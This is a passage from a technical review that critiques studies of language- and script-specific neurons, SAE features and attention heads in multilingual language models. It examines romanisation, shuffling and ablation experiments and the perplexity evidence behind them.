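The script experiment used FLORES+, a collection of professionally translated sentences, in 11 languages. Nine of these (Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Urdu, Russian, Bulgarian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean) don't use the Latin alphabet. A program converted them to Latin letters in two versions, one with diacritics ("rājadhānī") and one without ("rajadhani"). Verma and colleagues then selected neurons and SAE features from scratch on each version. They used LAPE for the neurons and, for the features, an adaptation of LAPE from *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025). To qualify, a feature had to be active in at least 98% of the texts in some language and on at least 10% of that language's tokens.

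They compared the sets by Jaccard similarity, which for two sets *A* and *B* is

*J*(*A*, *B*) = (number of units in both) / (number of units in at least one)

Suppose the method selects 100 units on Devanagari text and 100 on romanised text, and 46 are the same. The two sets contain 154 different units in total, so the score is 46/154, or 0.30. A score of 0.30 therefore means that nearly half of each set is shared, rather than 30%. Two random draws of 1% of a model's neurons would score about 0.005.

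### Romanised text

For most languages, the sets for native and romanised text had a similarity below 0.3. It was typically about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. If the sets are the same size, about 20% of the units in one set also appear in the other in the smaller model, and about 40% in the larger one. Verma and colleagues call the sets "near-disjoint", which fits the smaller model better. The two Gemma models also had low overlap.

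In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between neurons rose to about 0.3 around layer 9 of 16 and then fell, while the overlap between SAE features stayed low throughout. The larger models showed a similar modest rise in the middle layers. If any units in these models represent a language independently of its script, they are most likely in the middle layers.

Romanised text shared almost no units with English. Verma and colleagues conclude that romanised Hindi has its own internal representation, separate from both Devanagari Hindi and English. But their method, LAPE, would give a low overlap with English in any case. All 11 languages in the romanised run are in Latin letters, so a unit that responds to Latin letters fires on all of them, and LAPE discards it for its high entropy. These units are the most likely to link romanised Hindi with English.

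The two romanised versions share a language and script and differ only in diacritics, yet their sets of units overlapped only slightly more with each other than either did with the native-script set. There are two possible explanations, neither specific to script. Either the units respond to quite specific spellings, or the selection is unstable and changes with small edits to the text.

Comparisons between languages suggest that LAPE neurons depend on spelling. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gurgurov and colleagues found that Swedish and Danish share about three quarters of their LAPE neurons (a Jaccard similarity of roughly 0.6). These two similarly spelled languages therefore share far more of these neurons than a single language written in two scripts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that most LAPE neurons represent a language. However, languages with different scripts can also share LAPE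 neurons. In SeaLLMs-v3-7B, Rahmanisa and colleagues found moderate overlap between Vietnamese, which uses Latin letters, and Thai, which has its own script.

### Shuffled text

In the second experiment, Verma and colleagues randomly shuffled the words of each sentence in FLORES+ and two other multilingual datasets. On average, about 75 in 100 units stayed the same, a similarity of about 0.60. The similarity was often above 0.7 for Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and the languages in Cyrillic script. In Llama-3.2-1B, it was lower for the SAE features of several Latin-script languages, but not for the neurons. The larger models gave similar results.

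Chinese, Japanese and Thai are normally written without spaces between words. A program that shuffles the pieces of text between spaces would leave sentences in these languages almost unchanged, and Verma and colleagues don't describe splitting the text into words first. Korean, Russian and Bulgarian do use spaces, so the general result doesn't depend on those three languages.

The high overlap is not very surprising, because LAPE depends only on how often a unit fires, and shuffling whole words leaves nearly all of the tokens unchanged. The experiment shows that few of the selected units depend on word order, so few can be tracking Hindi syntax, but it doesn't show that the units still selected after shuffling are abstract.

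### What the surviving units have in common

Verma and colleagues next tested whether the units carry information about how languages are related and built. They used lang2vec, a database that describes each language by its family, grammar and sound system. One entry might record whether the verb usually comes last, with 1 for Hindi and 0 for English. For every unit and every property, they fitted a simple regression across languages:

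property of language *k* = *β* × (average activation of the unit on language *k*) + error

They fitted this on four fifths of the languages, predicted the property for the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every language had been in the test group. They scored the predictions with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. For each unit they took the best *R*² within each group of properties (family, syntax and phonology), then averaged over units.

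Units selected in both scripts scored highest, for both neurons and SAE features in Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, although the differences among Gemma's neurons were small. But in the shuffling comparison, neurons selected only on normal text, only on shuffled text or on both had similar scores, and SAE features selected on both scored lowest.

The likely reason is that romanisation eliminates far more units than shuffling, which removes very few. Romanisation removes the units that respond to particular letters or tokens, so those that remain must respond to something else that differs between languages, and many such differences follow language family and grammar. The units that remain after shuffling are a mixture of letter detectors and all the other kinds.

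Another possible explanation is that units selected twice have a stronger preference for certain languages, which would help them predict any property. But they did no better in the shuffling experiment, which is evidence against this.

A bigger problem is that there are only 11 languages, so each round of testing has only two or three to predict. Russian and Bulgarian are the only Slavic languages among the 11 and the only ones written in Cyrillic, so a Cyrillic detector would look like a detector of Slavic languages. Taking the best of many properties also raises the scores, because with so few languages some property will fit by luck. These problems affect every group of units, so the ranking may still be right, but the scores mean little. As with any probe, a high score also doesn't show that the model uses the information.

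### Unfamiliar text and other explanations

The sets might differ simply because the models have seen little romanised text and don't understand it. Verma and colleagues checked this by having the models translate the sentences into English after eight examples. They scored the translations with BERTScore, which uses another language model to compare the meaning of two texts. Here are the scores for six languages, with native script first and romanised text second:

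| Language | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.68 / 0.42 | 0.75 / 0.67 | 0.76 / 0.72 |
| Bulgarian | 0.66 / 0.36 | 0.77 / 0.62 | 0.79 / 0.69 |
| Hindi | 0.58 / 0.14 | 0.72 / 0.42 | 0.76 / 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.60 / 0.12 | 0.69 / 0.29 | 0.72 / 0.33 |
| Urdu | 0.47 / 0.07 | 0.68 / 0.19 | 0.73 / 0.32 |
| Japanese | 0.54 / 0.08 | 0.67 / 0.14 | 0.71 / 0.19 |

They conclude that the larger models understand romanised text and that unfamiliarity can't explain the low overlap. This is convincing for Russian, because the larger models translate it almost equally well in both scripts and still select mostly different units. But the models can barely read romanised Japanese and Urdu, so the conclusion isn't convincing for those languages. The argument is weakest for Llama-3.2-1B, which was the source of most of the detailed results and scored only 0.14 on romanised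 Hindi. The overlap also more than doubled between Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B as the translations improved. This increase would be expected if unfamiliarity reduced the overlap, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

The romanised text was also unusual. Verma and colleagues produced it with the ICU Transliterator, a standard software tool that converts text by fixed rules. Its Hindi keeps vowels that speakers drop, giving "bharata ki rajadhani" where most people would type "Bharat ki rajdhani". Japanese may have come out worse. Johannes Sasongko points out on his blog that the tool's general setting gives Chinese characters their Mandarin readings even in Japanese text, so the name for Tokyo would become "dōng jīng". Verma and colleagues don't say which setting they used, but if they used the general one, it could explain part of the low Japanese score. They used Dakshina,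 a dataset with more natural romanisation of South Asian languages, only as a supplement because its sentences don't correspond across languages.

Hard cutoffs can also exaggerate the differences. An SAE feature that is active in 98% of Devanagari texts and 97% of romanised ones counts as lost, although its behaviour hardly changed. Romanisation tended to raise neurons' firing rates, even among neurons selected in both scripts, which would move some of them across a cutoff. Directly comparing each unit's firing rates in the two scripts would avoid this problem.

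Tokenisation is harder to rule out. Llama-3's tokeniser breaks Devanagari characters into fragments, but splits romanised Hindi into pieces of Latin-letter words. Verma and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because the overlap stays low well beyond the first layers. But LAPE's firing rates depend on the number and kind of tokens, which differ between the scripts at every layer. Romanisation by itself changes the characters and the tokens together. *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary* (2025), a study of why transliteration helps models transfer knowledge between languages, separates the effects of shared characters, shared tokens and shared sounds.

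### Studies that find sharing across scripts

In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They had Gemma-2-9B translate a word such as "elephant" from Hindi into Italian and saved the residual stream at the last token of the Hindi word. They then copied it into a prompt that asked for the translation of a different word from Malayalam into Italian. If they copied it from an early enough layer onwards, the model wrote the Italian for "elephant". When they repeated this with the Hindi word in Latin letters, the probability of the Italian word was almost the same as with the original script, whichever layer they started from. The KL divergence between the two results (a measure of how much two distributions differ, with 0 for identical ones) was below 0.01. Averaging over several Indian languages gave the same outcome.

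This is good evidence that the model extracts the same meaning from a word in either script. It provides little evidence about language control, because the Malayalam prompt had already set the output language to Italian. A model could use different Hindi units for each script and still map both to the same concept of an elephant.

Saji and colleagues also conclude that the model understands romanised text about as well as text in the native script, but the two studies disagree on this point. In Verma and colleagues' translation test, Gemma-2-9B scored 0.53 on romanised Hindi and 0.76 on Devanagari. The results probably differ because Saji and colleagues used single common words romanised by a trained transliteration model, while Verma and colleagues used whole sentences romanised by the ICU tool.

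Saji and colleagues also used the logit lens to look for romanised pieces of a word in the last ten layers, before the model wrote the word in its native script. They found such pieces in six of seven languages, all but Chinese. The pieces were rare at the start of a word (at most 1% of cases in most languages) and more common at the end (up to 20%). This suggests one way shared meaning and script-specific units could coexist. The model could select a word first and convert it to the right script near the output.

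Gurgurov and colleagues' work on script choice is consistent with this. They compared 900 Hindi and Arabic sentences in both scripts and found that the internal vectors for the two versions became less similar with depth and were easiest to tell apart in the late layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe could hardly separate the scripts in the early layers, which is surprising because the input tokens are completely different. In Aya-Expanse-8B, the probe did well at most depths. The late separation, which also appears in their other measures, is the more reliable finding.

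#### Serbian, a language with two native scripts

Serbian avoids some of the problems with romanised Hindi, because people ordinarily write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters and simple rules convert one into the other. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, objects that Verma and colleagues' romanised text is largely synthetic, so that romanisation changed both the script and how natural the text was. He compared the SAE features active on 300 FLORES+ sentences in Serbian, Russian and English. These are the average Jaccard similarities in Gemma-3-27B:

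| Pair of texts | Similarity |
|---|---|
| The same Serbian sentence in Cyrillic and Latin letters | 0.73 |
| An English sentence and its paraphrase | 0.63 |
| The same sentence in Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it | 0.39 |
| Unrelated English and Russian sentences | 0.13 |

Changing the script made less difference than changing the language or the wording. In Llama-3.1-8B the similarity between the two scripts was lower, at 0.48, but still the highest of the comparisons. Tokenisation seemed to matter little, since the difference in token count between the two versions explained only about 3% of the variation in similarity from sentence to sentence. Nearly every pair also differed in the tokens themselves, and that could still have had an effect.

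These similarities can't be compared directly with Verma and colleagues' figures. Karne counted every feature active at the last token of a sentence, about 22 per text in one middle layer, and many of these represent the topic. LAPE excludes such features because they fire in every language. Karne also measured where the scripts differ least, since the last token is usually a full stop, which is the same in both. This doesn't explain why matching sentences overlap more than unrelated ones, because unrelated sentences end in full stops too.

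Karne's earlier Serbian study includes a comparison more directly relevant to language. It used 30 sets of sentences and Gemma-3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts had an average similarity of 0.28, compared with 0.19 for unrelated Serbian and English sentences. Since neither pair shares a meaning, the extra overlap may come from features that respond to Serbian in either script. But the gap shrank from about 0.17 in the smallest model to 0.05 in the largest, so if the largest model has such features, they are a small part of what is active.

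Script still affected features that seemed to track meaning. In the later study, Karne picked features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, then checked whether they also fired on the Serbian version in each script. At layer 16 of Gemma-3-27B, they failed to fire about equally often in the two scripts. At layer 53, they failed to fire on 34.6% of the Cyrillic sentences and 25.6% of the Latin ones. Karne suggests that this is because Serbian Cyrillic is rarer online and therefore in training data. So even though both scripts are natural for Serbian, comparing them doesn't completely separate the effect of script from that of familiarity.

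Speech provides a different kind of experimental control because it has no script. *Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration* (2026) studied speech recognition in Serbian and Mandarin, where the model must choose between two scripts for the same sounds, and steered that choice with script vectors. The work concerns script rather than language, but it shows that a model can have a script setting that doesn't come from the letters in its input.

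Most of these results are compatible because they concern different units. Verma and colleagues studied the small fraction of units that distinguish languages, and found that most of them change with the spelling. Saji and colleagues and Karne studied word meaning and overall activity, and found that much of it stays the same. The latter findings conflict with Verma and colleagues' broader claim that models process different scripts through "disjoint subspaces". That claim may be true of the units LAPE selects, but it can't be true of the model's activity as a whole.

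The low overlap suggests that the LAPE neurons for Hindi, as a group, don't represent Hindi abstractly. A smaller abstract component could still exist, either among the 20 to 40% of units that remained after romanisation or in the attention heads, which weren't tested.

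## Disabling the units that survive a rewrite

Rewriting a text shows which units respond to its script or word order, but not whether the model depends on those units to write. To test that, Verma and colleagues disabled them and measured how well the model still predicted ordinary text. The surface-invariance account comes from these experiments, but the results only partly support it for word order and mostly contradict it for script.

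### How the neurons were chosen and disabled

Verma and colleagues intervened only on feed-forward neurons, not on SAE features, in Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Their earlier comparisons had divided each language's neurons in two ways. For Hindi, the first division separated neurons that passed LAPE's test on both normal and shuffled text (shuffling-overlap neurons) from those that passed only on normal text (only-unshuffled neurons). The second separated neurons that passed in both Devanagari and Latin letters (romanisation-overlap neurons) from those that passed only in Devanagari (only-native neurons).

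They used a different method for each division. They set the neurons from the shuffling experiment to zero. For the neurons from the romanisation experiment, they replaced each activation with the neuron's average on another language. Hindi neurons took their English averages while the model processed Hindi, and English neurons took their Hindi averages while it processed English. With both methods, they changed the whole group in every layer at once.

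They ran each test on the first 100 FLORES+ sentences in the language and calculated the perplexity ratio. As a control, they repeated the test after disabling an equal number of neurons drawn at random from the whole model.

English has only-native neurons, even though romanisation doesn't change English text, because LAPE drops detectors of Latin letters once all 11 languages are in Latin script. The English only-native neurons are therefore probably mostly such detectors. The English romanisation-overlap neurons still distinguish English from romanised Hindi or Russian, so they are better candidates for representing English itself.

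### Perplexity and mixed scripts

These are the average perplexity ratios for three of the four groups. A ratio of 1 means no change.

| Neurons and treatment | Text | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling-overlap, set to zero | Hindi | 2.79 | 4.35 | 1.11 |
| | English | 1.12 | 0.93 | 3.05 |
| Romanisation-overlap, given the other language's average | Hindi | 1.05 | 1.06 | 2.23 |
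| | English | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Only-native, given the other language's average | Hindi | 0.31 | 7.74 | 0.68 |
| | English | 1.50 | 0.82 | 5.21 |

In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the shuffling-overlap neurons nearly tripled perplexity on Hindi and raised it by 22% on Chinese and by 12% on English and French. Removing the only-unshuffled neurons raised it by 8% on Hindi and lowered it slightly on the other three languages. Removing random neurons from this model never changed perplexity by more than 6%. In Llama-3-8B, removing the shuffling-overlap neurons had an even larger effect on Hindi, but English perplexity fell, and French perplexity changed no more than it did when random neurons were removed. The strong effect in the Llama models is therefore on Hindi, and it may not hold for languages in general.

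The models' text is more informative than the ratios. With its shuffling-overlap neurons disabled, Llama-3.2-1B began to mix scripts inside Hindi words. In one continuation, it wrote the Devanagari letter for "k" followed by "riminal charges were filed against them" in Latin letters. In another, it wrote the Hindi word for "tenants" with Latin letters in the middle. Some continuations switched completely to English.

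Gemma-2-2B also mixed languages while keeping the meaning. Continuing a Hindi news report about a diagnostic device, it described the device as simple, cheap and reliable, using the Russian word for "simple", the Hindi word for "cheap" and the Urdu word for "reliable", each in its own script. In a Chinese sentence, it wrote the Thai word for "season" where the undisturbed model had written the Chinese one. This is a loss of language control in the strict sense, because the substituted words fit the meaning of the sentence and are wrong only in their language.

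Verma and colleagues conclude that these neurons don't handle syntax, because Gemma's text stayed fluent. They also report that mixing inside words didn't occur when they removed random or only-unshuffled neurons. But they print selected examples and don't count how often the mixing happens. The meaning didn't always survive. One Llama continuation turned a footballer's 49 games for his club into his age.

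In the romanisation experiment, the only-native neurons had the larger effect in the Llama models. Setting the romanisation-overlap neurons to their English averages raised Hindi perplexity by only 5% or 6%. Doing the same to the only-native neurons made the 1B model switch from Hindi to fluent English in many continuations. Its Hindi perplexity fell by more than two thirds, while the 8B model's rose almost eightfold. English perplexity also moved in opposite directions, rising by half in the 1B model and falling by 18% in the 8B model. Verma and colleagues nonetheless describe the two models as qualitatively similar, since both are very sensitive to these neurons.

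Gemma doesn't fit the Llama pattern. Setting the romanisation-overlap neurons to their English values more than doubled Gemma's Hindi perplexity, while doing the same to the only-native neurons reduced it by about a third. Verma and colleagues describe the overlap neurons' effects in Gemma as smaller and more symmetric, which is true of English but not of Hindi.

### Two meanings of "invariant"

Verma and colleagues sum up these experiments in their main text as "Causal importance aligns with invariance to surface perturbations", and they apply this to both script and word order. This treats romanisation and shuffling as versions of one test, although a neuron that detects Devanagari letters still responds when the words are shuffled but not when the text is romanised.

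The overlap figures suggest that most shuffling-overlap neurons are like this. Suppose LAPE selects 100 neurons for Hindi in Llama-3.2-1B. If Hindi is typical, about 75 of them survive shuffling and about 80 drop out under romanisation. Since there are only 100 neurons, at least 55 of the 75 shuffling-overlap neurons, or nearly three quarters, must also be only-native neurons. This is a rough estimate, because the two experiments used partly different texts and languages. But if it is close, Verma and colleagues mostly disabled the same neurons in both experiments, and called them invariant in one and tied to surface form in the other.

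In both experiments, the neurons that matter most for Hindi in the Llama models are the ones that respond to Devanagari, or to particular tokens written in it. Zeroing them makes other scripts appear in the text, and giving them English values can turn the output into English. The neurons that respond to Hindi in either script have little effect.

Verma and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves in the appendix. They write that the shuffling-overlap neurons support regularity of script and word pieces, that representations not tied to script are not causally important for generation, and that "script-related neurons are most causally important". This is hard to reconcile with their main text, which says that neurons stable under changes of script are necessary for generation. The appendix fits the Llama results better. The main text also says that the romanisation-overlap neurons support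 stable generation when the script changes, but the reported tests can't show this because they use text in its usual script.

#### Larger groups and LAPE's own pattern

Part of the difference between the groups may come from their sizes. On the same estimates, the shuffling-overlap group in Llama-3.2-1B is about three times as large as the only-unshuffled group, and the only-native group is about four times as large as the romanisation-overlap group. In both cases, the larger group had the larger effect on Hindi. The random controls don't rule out this explanation, because each has as many neurons as the group it is compared with and so shows only that the selected neurons matter more than random ones. Testing whether a shuffling-overlap neuron matters more than an only-unshuffled one would require comparing the damage per neuron or removing equal numbers from both groups.

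*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* set all of LAPE's neurons for a language to zero in Llama-3.1-8B, without testing whether any of them survive a rewrite. Perplexity rose by 0.4% on English, 13% on French and 32% on Chinese, and more than fivefold on Japanese. This closely resembles what Verma and colleagues found for shuffling-overlap neurons, where English and French changed little and Hindi, which also uses a non-Latin script, changed a lot. Since most LAPE neurons survive shuffling, removing the survivors is not very different from removing all of them. The large effect on Hindi may therefore reflect which neurons LAPE selects rather than anything special about surviving the shuffle.

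The same study suggests two reasons why English changed so little. LAPE found far fewer neurons for English than for Japanese (61 against 871), and even if it had found the others, zeroing them would have shown little effect. The English neurons that the study found by its own method have average activations close to zero on English, so setting them to zero barely changes them. Zeroing them raised English perplexity by only about 1%, far less than replacing their values with averages from other languages. The small English effect in the Llama models is therefore weak evidence that English needs no dedicated neurons.

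### What a perplexity ratio can hide

Verma and colleagues attribute the ratio of 0.31 for Hindi to the switch to English. Perplexity fell because many continuations became fluent English, to which the model assigns a higher probability than Hindi. They rightly warn that the fall isn't an improvement.

But this explanation works only if Verma and colleagues calculated perplexity on text that the model had written itself. Researchers normally calculate it on text given to the model, and *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), a study of neurons that are critical to a model's output, defines it this way. On a given Hindi sentence, a model that leans towards English should assign the next Hindi word a lower probability, so its perplexity should rise. That would explain the 8B model's ratio of 7.74 but not the 1B model's 0.31. Verma and colleagues say they measured perplexity on the FLORES+ sentences,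 which suggests that they used given text rather than the model's own.

If perplexity was measured on the model's own writing, the ratio compares two different texts and can fall for reasons unrelated to language. For example, repetitive text is very easy for a model to predict. One continuation from Llama-3.2-1B without its shuffling-overlap neurons got stuck repeating "clonal DNA", with the first letter in Devanagari. That text is badly broken but would get a low perplexity.

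Even on a fixed text, perplexity can fall without the model switching languages. Rahmanisa and colleagues found that amplifying a language's LAPE neurons in Gemma2-9B modestly lowered perplexity on text in most languages. Amplifying the French neurons also lowered it on English text. A ratio below 1 therefore needs to be checked directly against the output, for example by measuring the share of continuations in each language.

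Perplexity can also completely miss a loss of language control. Disabling Gemma-2-2B's shuffling-overlap neurons made it mix Hindi with Russian and Urdu, yet its Hindi perplexity rose by only 11%, which was not significantly different from the random control (*p* = 0.17). In Chinese, the model inserted Thai and English, but perplexity fell by 16%. If these examples are typical, the most direct evidence about language control in Gemma is this language mixing, which perplexity, the main measure, did not detect.

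#### Very high starting perplexities

The models also seem to have predicted the text very badly before any intervention. Verma and colleagues report both the average ratio and the average change in perplexity, and together these give an estimate of the starting value:

starting perplexity ≈ change in perplexity / (ratio − 1)

For English in Llama-3.2-1B, removing the shuffling-overlap neurons raised perplexity by 272.3, with a ratio of 1.116, which implies a starting perplexity of about 2,350 (272.3 / 0.116). This is approximate because an average of ratios is not the same as a ratio of averages, but estimates from the other English results for this model are similar, at about 2,260 to 2,360. The Hindi estimates range more widely, from about 1,100 to 3,700, and most of the Chinese ones are above 10,000. For English in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, the estimates are between about 250 and 290.

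A perplexity of 2,350 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 2,350 tokens at every step. Models like these normally score in the tens or lower on ordinary English. The cause could be technical. For example, the text may have lacked the special token that marks its beginning, the calculation may have included the padding added to make sentences equally long, or a few extreme sentences may have dominated the average.

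Such high values make the ratios hard to interpret. If most of the perplexity comes from something other than the text's language, an intervention could change the ratio greatly by affecting that other factor. The comparison with random neurons doesn't remove this problem, because the two groups of neurons could affect that factor differently. The mixed-script examples don't depend on the perplexity calculation, but a badly formatted input could have affected them too.

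### Random neurons as a control

The controls worked much better in Llama-3.2-1B than in Gemma-2-2B. These are the ratios for Gemma when Verma and colleagues set each group, or an equal number of random neurons, to zero:

| Text | Shuffling-overlap | Its random control | Only-unshuffled | Its random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.05 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Hindi | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 2.56 |
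| French | 1.55 | 0.95 | 1.26 | 1.40 |
| Chinese | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 3.15 |

Removing random neurons cut perplexity on Chinese by 85% in one case and more than tripled it in another. Random damage shouldn't make a working model that much better at predicting text, so the 85% fall is another sign that something was wrong with the starting measurement. The two English controls are identical to three decimal places, which would be a strange coincidence if they came from separate draws of different sizes.

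Verma and colleagues interpret the Gemma results as the same pattern as in Llama, with the shuffling-overlap neurons causing the largest disruptions. The table supports this for English. For Chinese, they count a large increase relative to the random control, but perplexity fell, and the difference is large only because it fell much further under the control. They describe the effects of the only-unshuffled neurons as weaker and more variable, but removing those neurons changed Chinese perplexity by a factor of 12 and Hindi perplexity by a factor of 2.5, more than removing the shuffling-overlap neurons did in either language.

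By contrast, *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) used the same kind of control in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B and found that removing random neurons had a negligible effect on perplexity. The larger effects in Gemma-2-2B may have occurred because some random samples included neurons that the whole model depends on. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* reports that altering a handful of neurons can cripple a model's language abilities, and that perplexity is highly sensitive to such local disruptions. But a small random sample would usually miss a handful of neurons, whereas 7 of the 12 control results for Gemma-2-2B across both experiments changed perplexity by 40% or more.

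Setting neurons to zero may also disturb Gemma more than Llama. Zero is an arbitrary value, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the damage from setting units to zero with the damage from setting them to their average. The two correlated almost perfectly in Llama and four other models (0.988 to 0.999) but less well in Gemma (0.766). A greater disturbance in Gemma could explain some of the erratic results, but not a large improvement from removing random neurons.

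#### Matching more than the number of neurons

Even in Llama, the controls matched the selected neurons only in number. LAPE neurons cluster in certain layers, while the random ones come from all layers, so disabling the LAPE neurons might do more damage partly because of where they are. The selected neurons may also be more active on the test language, so setting them to zero would change them more. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* used a stricter random control that also matched neurons by layer, and it did almost no damage. This result makes it less likely that the neurons' location or the size of the change explains the whole Hindi effect in Llama, although that study used different neurons and replacement values.

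The very small *p*-values, some below 10⁻⁵⁰, come from comparing the selected and random neurons across 100 sentences. They show that the difference is consistent from sentence to sentence, but not how much the result would vary with another random draw. Gemma's controls suggest that it could vary a lot. For comparison, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) used 1,000 random draws, and another 1,000 from the same layers, to test the effects of individual heads on new data. Its top five heads clearly exceeded both sets of controls, but the evidence that they were specific to the task was still not robust.

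The mixing might also come from general damage, since removing important neurons may make a model worse at everything, including keeping scripts separate. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) raises the same concern about its own ablations, and proposes controls that do equal overall damage by removing different parameters. Gemma's random controls were erratic, and one came close to this by chance. Removing that set of neurons raised Hindi perplexity 2.56-fold, far more than removing the shuffling-overlap neurons did. Verma and colleagues report no mixing inside words after removing random neurons. If they checked the output from that set, this is good evidence that the mixing has a more specific cause than general damage.

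#### Removing Hindi or adding English

Another problem with the romanisation experiment is that it inserts values from another language. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads, separates a component's activity into its average and its variation around that average. Setting the component to zero removes both, while setting it to its average removes only the variation. Verma and colleagues removed the variation and also replaced the Hindi average with the English one. If the model then writes English, the cause may be the missing Hindi values or the added English ones.

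The value that replaces a neuron's activation can matter as much as the choice of neurons. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* set 616 Spanish neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to zero, and perplexity on Spanish rose by 18%. When it instead gave the same neurons their average values on other languages, perplexity rose more than sixfold. The ratio of 2.79 for zeroed shuffling-overlap neurons can't be directly compared with the 1.05 for romanisation-overlap neurons, because both the neurons and the method of disabling them differ.

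The romanisation experiment uses the same method on each group of neurons, so the comparison between groups is fairer. Inserting English values into the only-native neurons of Llama-3.2-1B caused a switch to English, but inserting them into the romanisation-overlap neurons had little effect. The switch may not depend entirely on the inserted values, because zeroing the shuffling-overlap neurons, most of which are probably also only-native neurons, also switched some Hindi continuations to English.

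### The search for an abstract module

Verma and colleagues doubt that a single module controls language, partly because their interventions did not isolate one. But they never disabled a set of neurons chosen for being abstract, such as those with the highest scores in their lang2vec tests or those that respond to Hindi in both scripts but not to Marathi. Perplexity also wouldn't reveal a selective loss of structure, because a model that started misplacing Hindi verbs could have the same perplexity ratio as one that started misspelling them.

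The romanisation-overlap neurons come closest to such a set, and their small effect in Llama is the best evidence here against an abstract variable for Hindi. If a few of these neurons held the value "Hindi", giving them English values should have pushed the model towards English. But the test sentences were in Devanagari, so the script-bound neurons were still active and could have kept the output in Hindi without the overlap neurons. Repeating the test on romanised Hindi would remove the script-bound neurons' influence. The variable could also be in feed-forward neurons that LAPE missed, or in another component of the model.

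If anything, Gemma's result supports the localised-abstraction account. Disabling its romanisation-overlap neurons, which respond to Hindi in both scripts, raised Hindi perplexity 2.23-fold, while the random control raised it by only 4%. Gemma's Hindi predictions therefore seem to depend on these neurons, as the account predicts. This is weak evidence, though, because it is one result from the model with the least reliable controls.

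The experiments are also little help in determining how many neurons are needed, because Verma and colleagues always changed a whole group at once, in all layers. Ten of the shuffling-overlap neurons might account for nearly all the damage to Hindi, or each might contribute a little. To find out which, they would have had to remove the neurons in steps and see how the damage grew.

Verma and colleagues' conclusion is easier to defend if it covers only word order. The narrower claim is that, among the neurons LAPE associates with Hindi, those that respond to its letters and tokens in any order help keep the output in Hindi and Devanagari, while those that depend on word order contribute much less. The Llama ratios support this, subject to the difference in group size, and the mixed scripts in both Llama and Gemma are what one would expect if it were true. Verma and colleagues also make a good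 case against relying on probes. In Llama-3.2-1B, the romanisation-overlap neurons best predicted language family and grammar, but changing them had little effect on the model's predictions.

This narrower conclusion doesn't support the surface-invariance account as stated. Neurons that keep responding when the words move but stop when the script changes are tied to surface form. If the damage is spread over many of them, they belong in the last row of the table in the first section, which neither account describes. The conclusion also leaves out attention heads, where influence and invariance may not go together.

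## Whether the heads that drive behaviour are the invariant ones

*Causality ≠ Invariance*, by Gustaw Opiełka, Hannes Rosenbusch and Claire Stevenson, ranks every attention head in a model twice, once by how much it affects the answer and once by how stable its output stays when the prompt changes form. The tops of the two rankings have almost no heads in common, whereas Verma and colleagues' neuron ablations had seemed to link importance with invariance.

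The behaviour was different, though, because the model had to infer a relation, such as "antonym", from a few examples in the prompt (in-context learning). The language of the answers was only one of the surface features that varied.

### Two rankings of the same heads

Take the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", where the right answer is "dirty". To find the influential heads, the researchers made a corrupted version, "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →", whose examples no longer illustrate a relation. They ran the model on it, replaced one head's output with that head's average over intact prompts, and measured the indirect effect as a change in probability. Averaging this over the corrupted prompts for each relation and format, and then over all of those sets, gives the head's average indirect effect (AIE):

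AIE = average of [ *p*(right answer, with the head replaced) − *p*(right answer, without) ]

The sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads is a function vector, which can make a model perform the task without any examples. For example, adding an antonym vector to the prompt "fast:" makes the model write "slow" (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*).

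For the second ranking, the researchers used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience. As Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, it describes a brain region or part of a model by which inputs it treats as alike. Here, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) between a head's outputs on every pair of prompts. They then compared these similarities with a list that has a 1 for each pair showing the same relation and a 0 for every other pair:

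concept score = Spearman correlation(similarity of outputs, same relation or not)

The Spearman correlation compares rankings rather than raw values. A head scores well if its output on English antonyms resembles its output on French antonyms more than its output on English plurals. Summing the outputs of the top heads gives a concept vector.

The study covered seven relations (antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural) in three formats. One format used English words, another used French or Spanish words, and the third was multiple choice in English. With 50 prompts for each combination, there were 1,050 prompts and about 550,000 pairs. These are the numbers of heads that the two rankings shared:

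| Model | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 13 |

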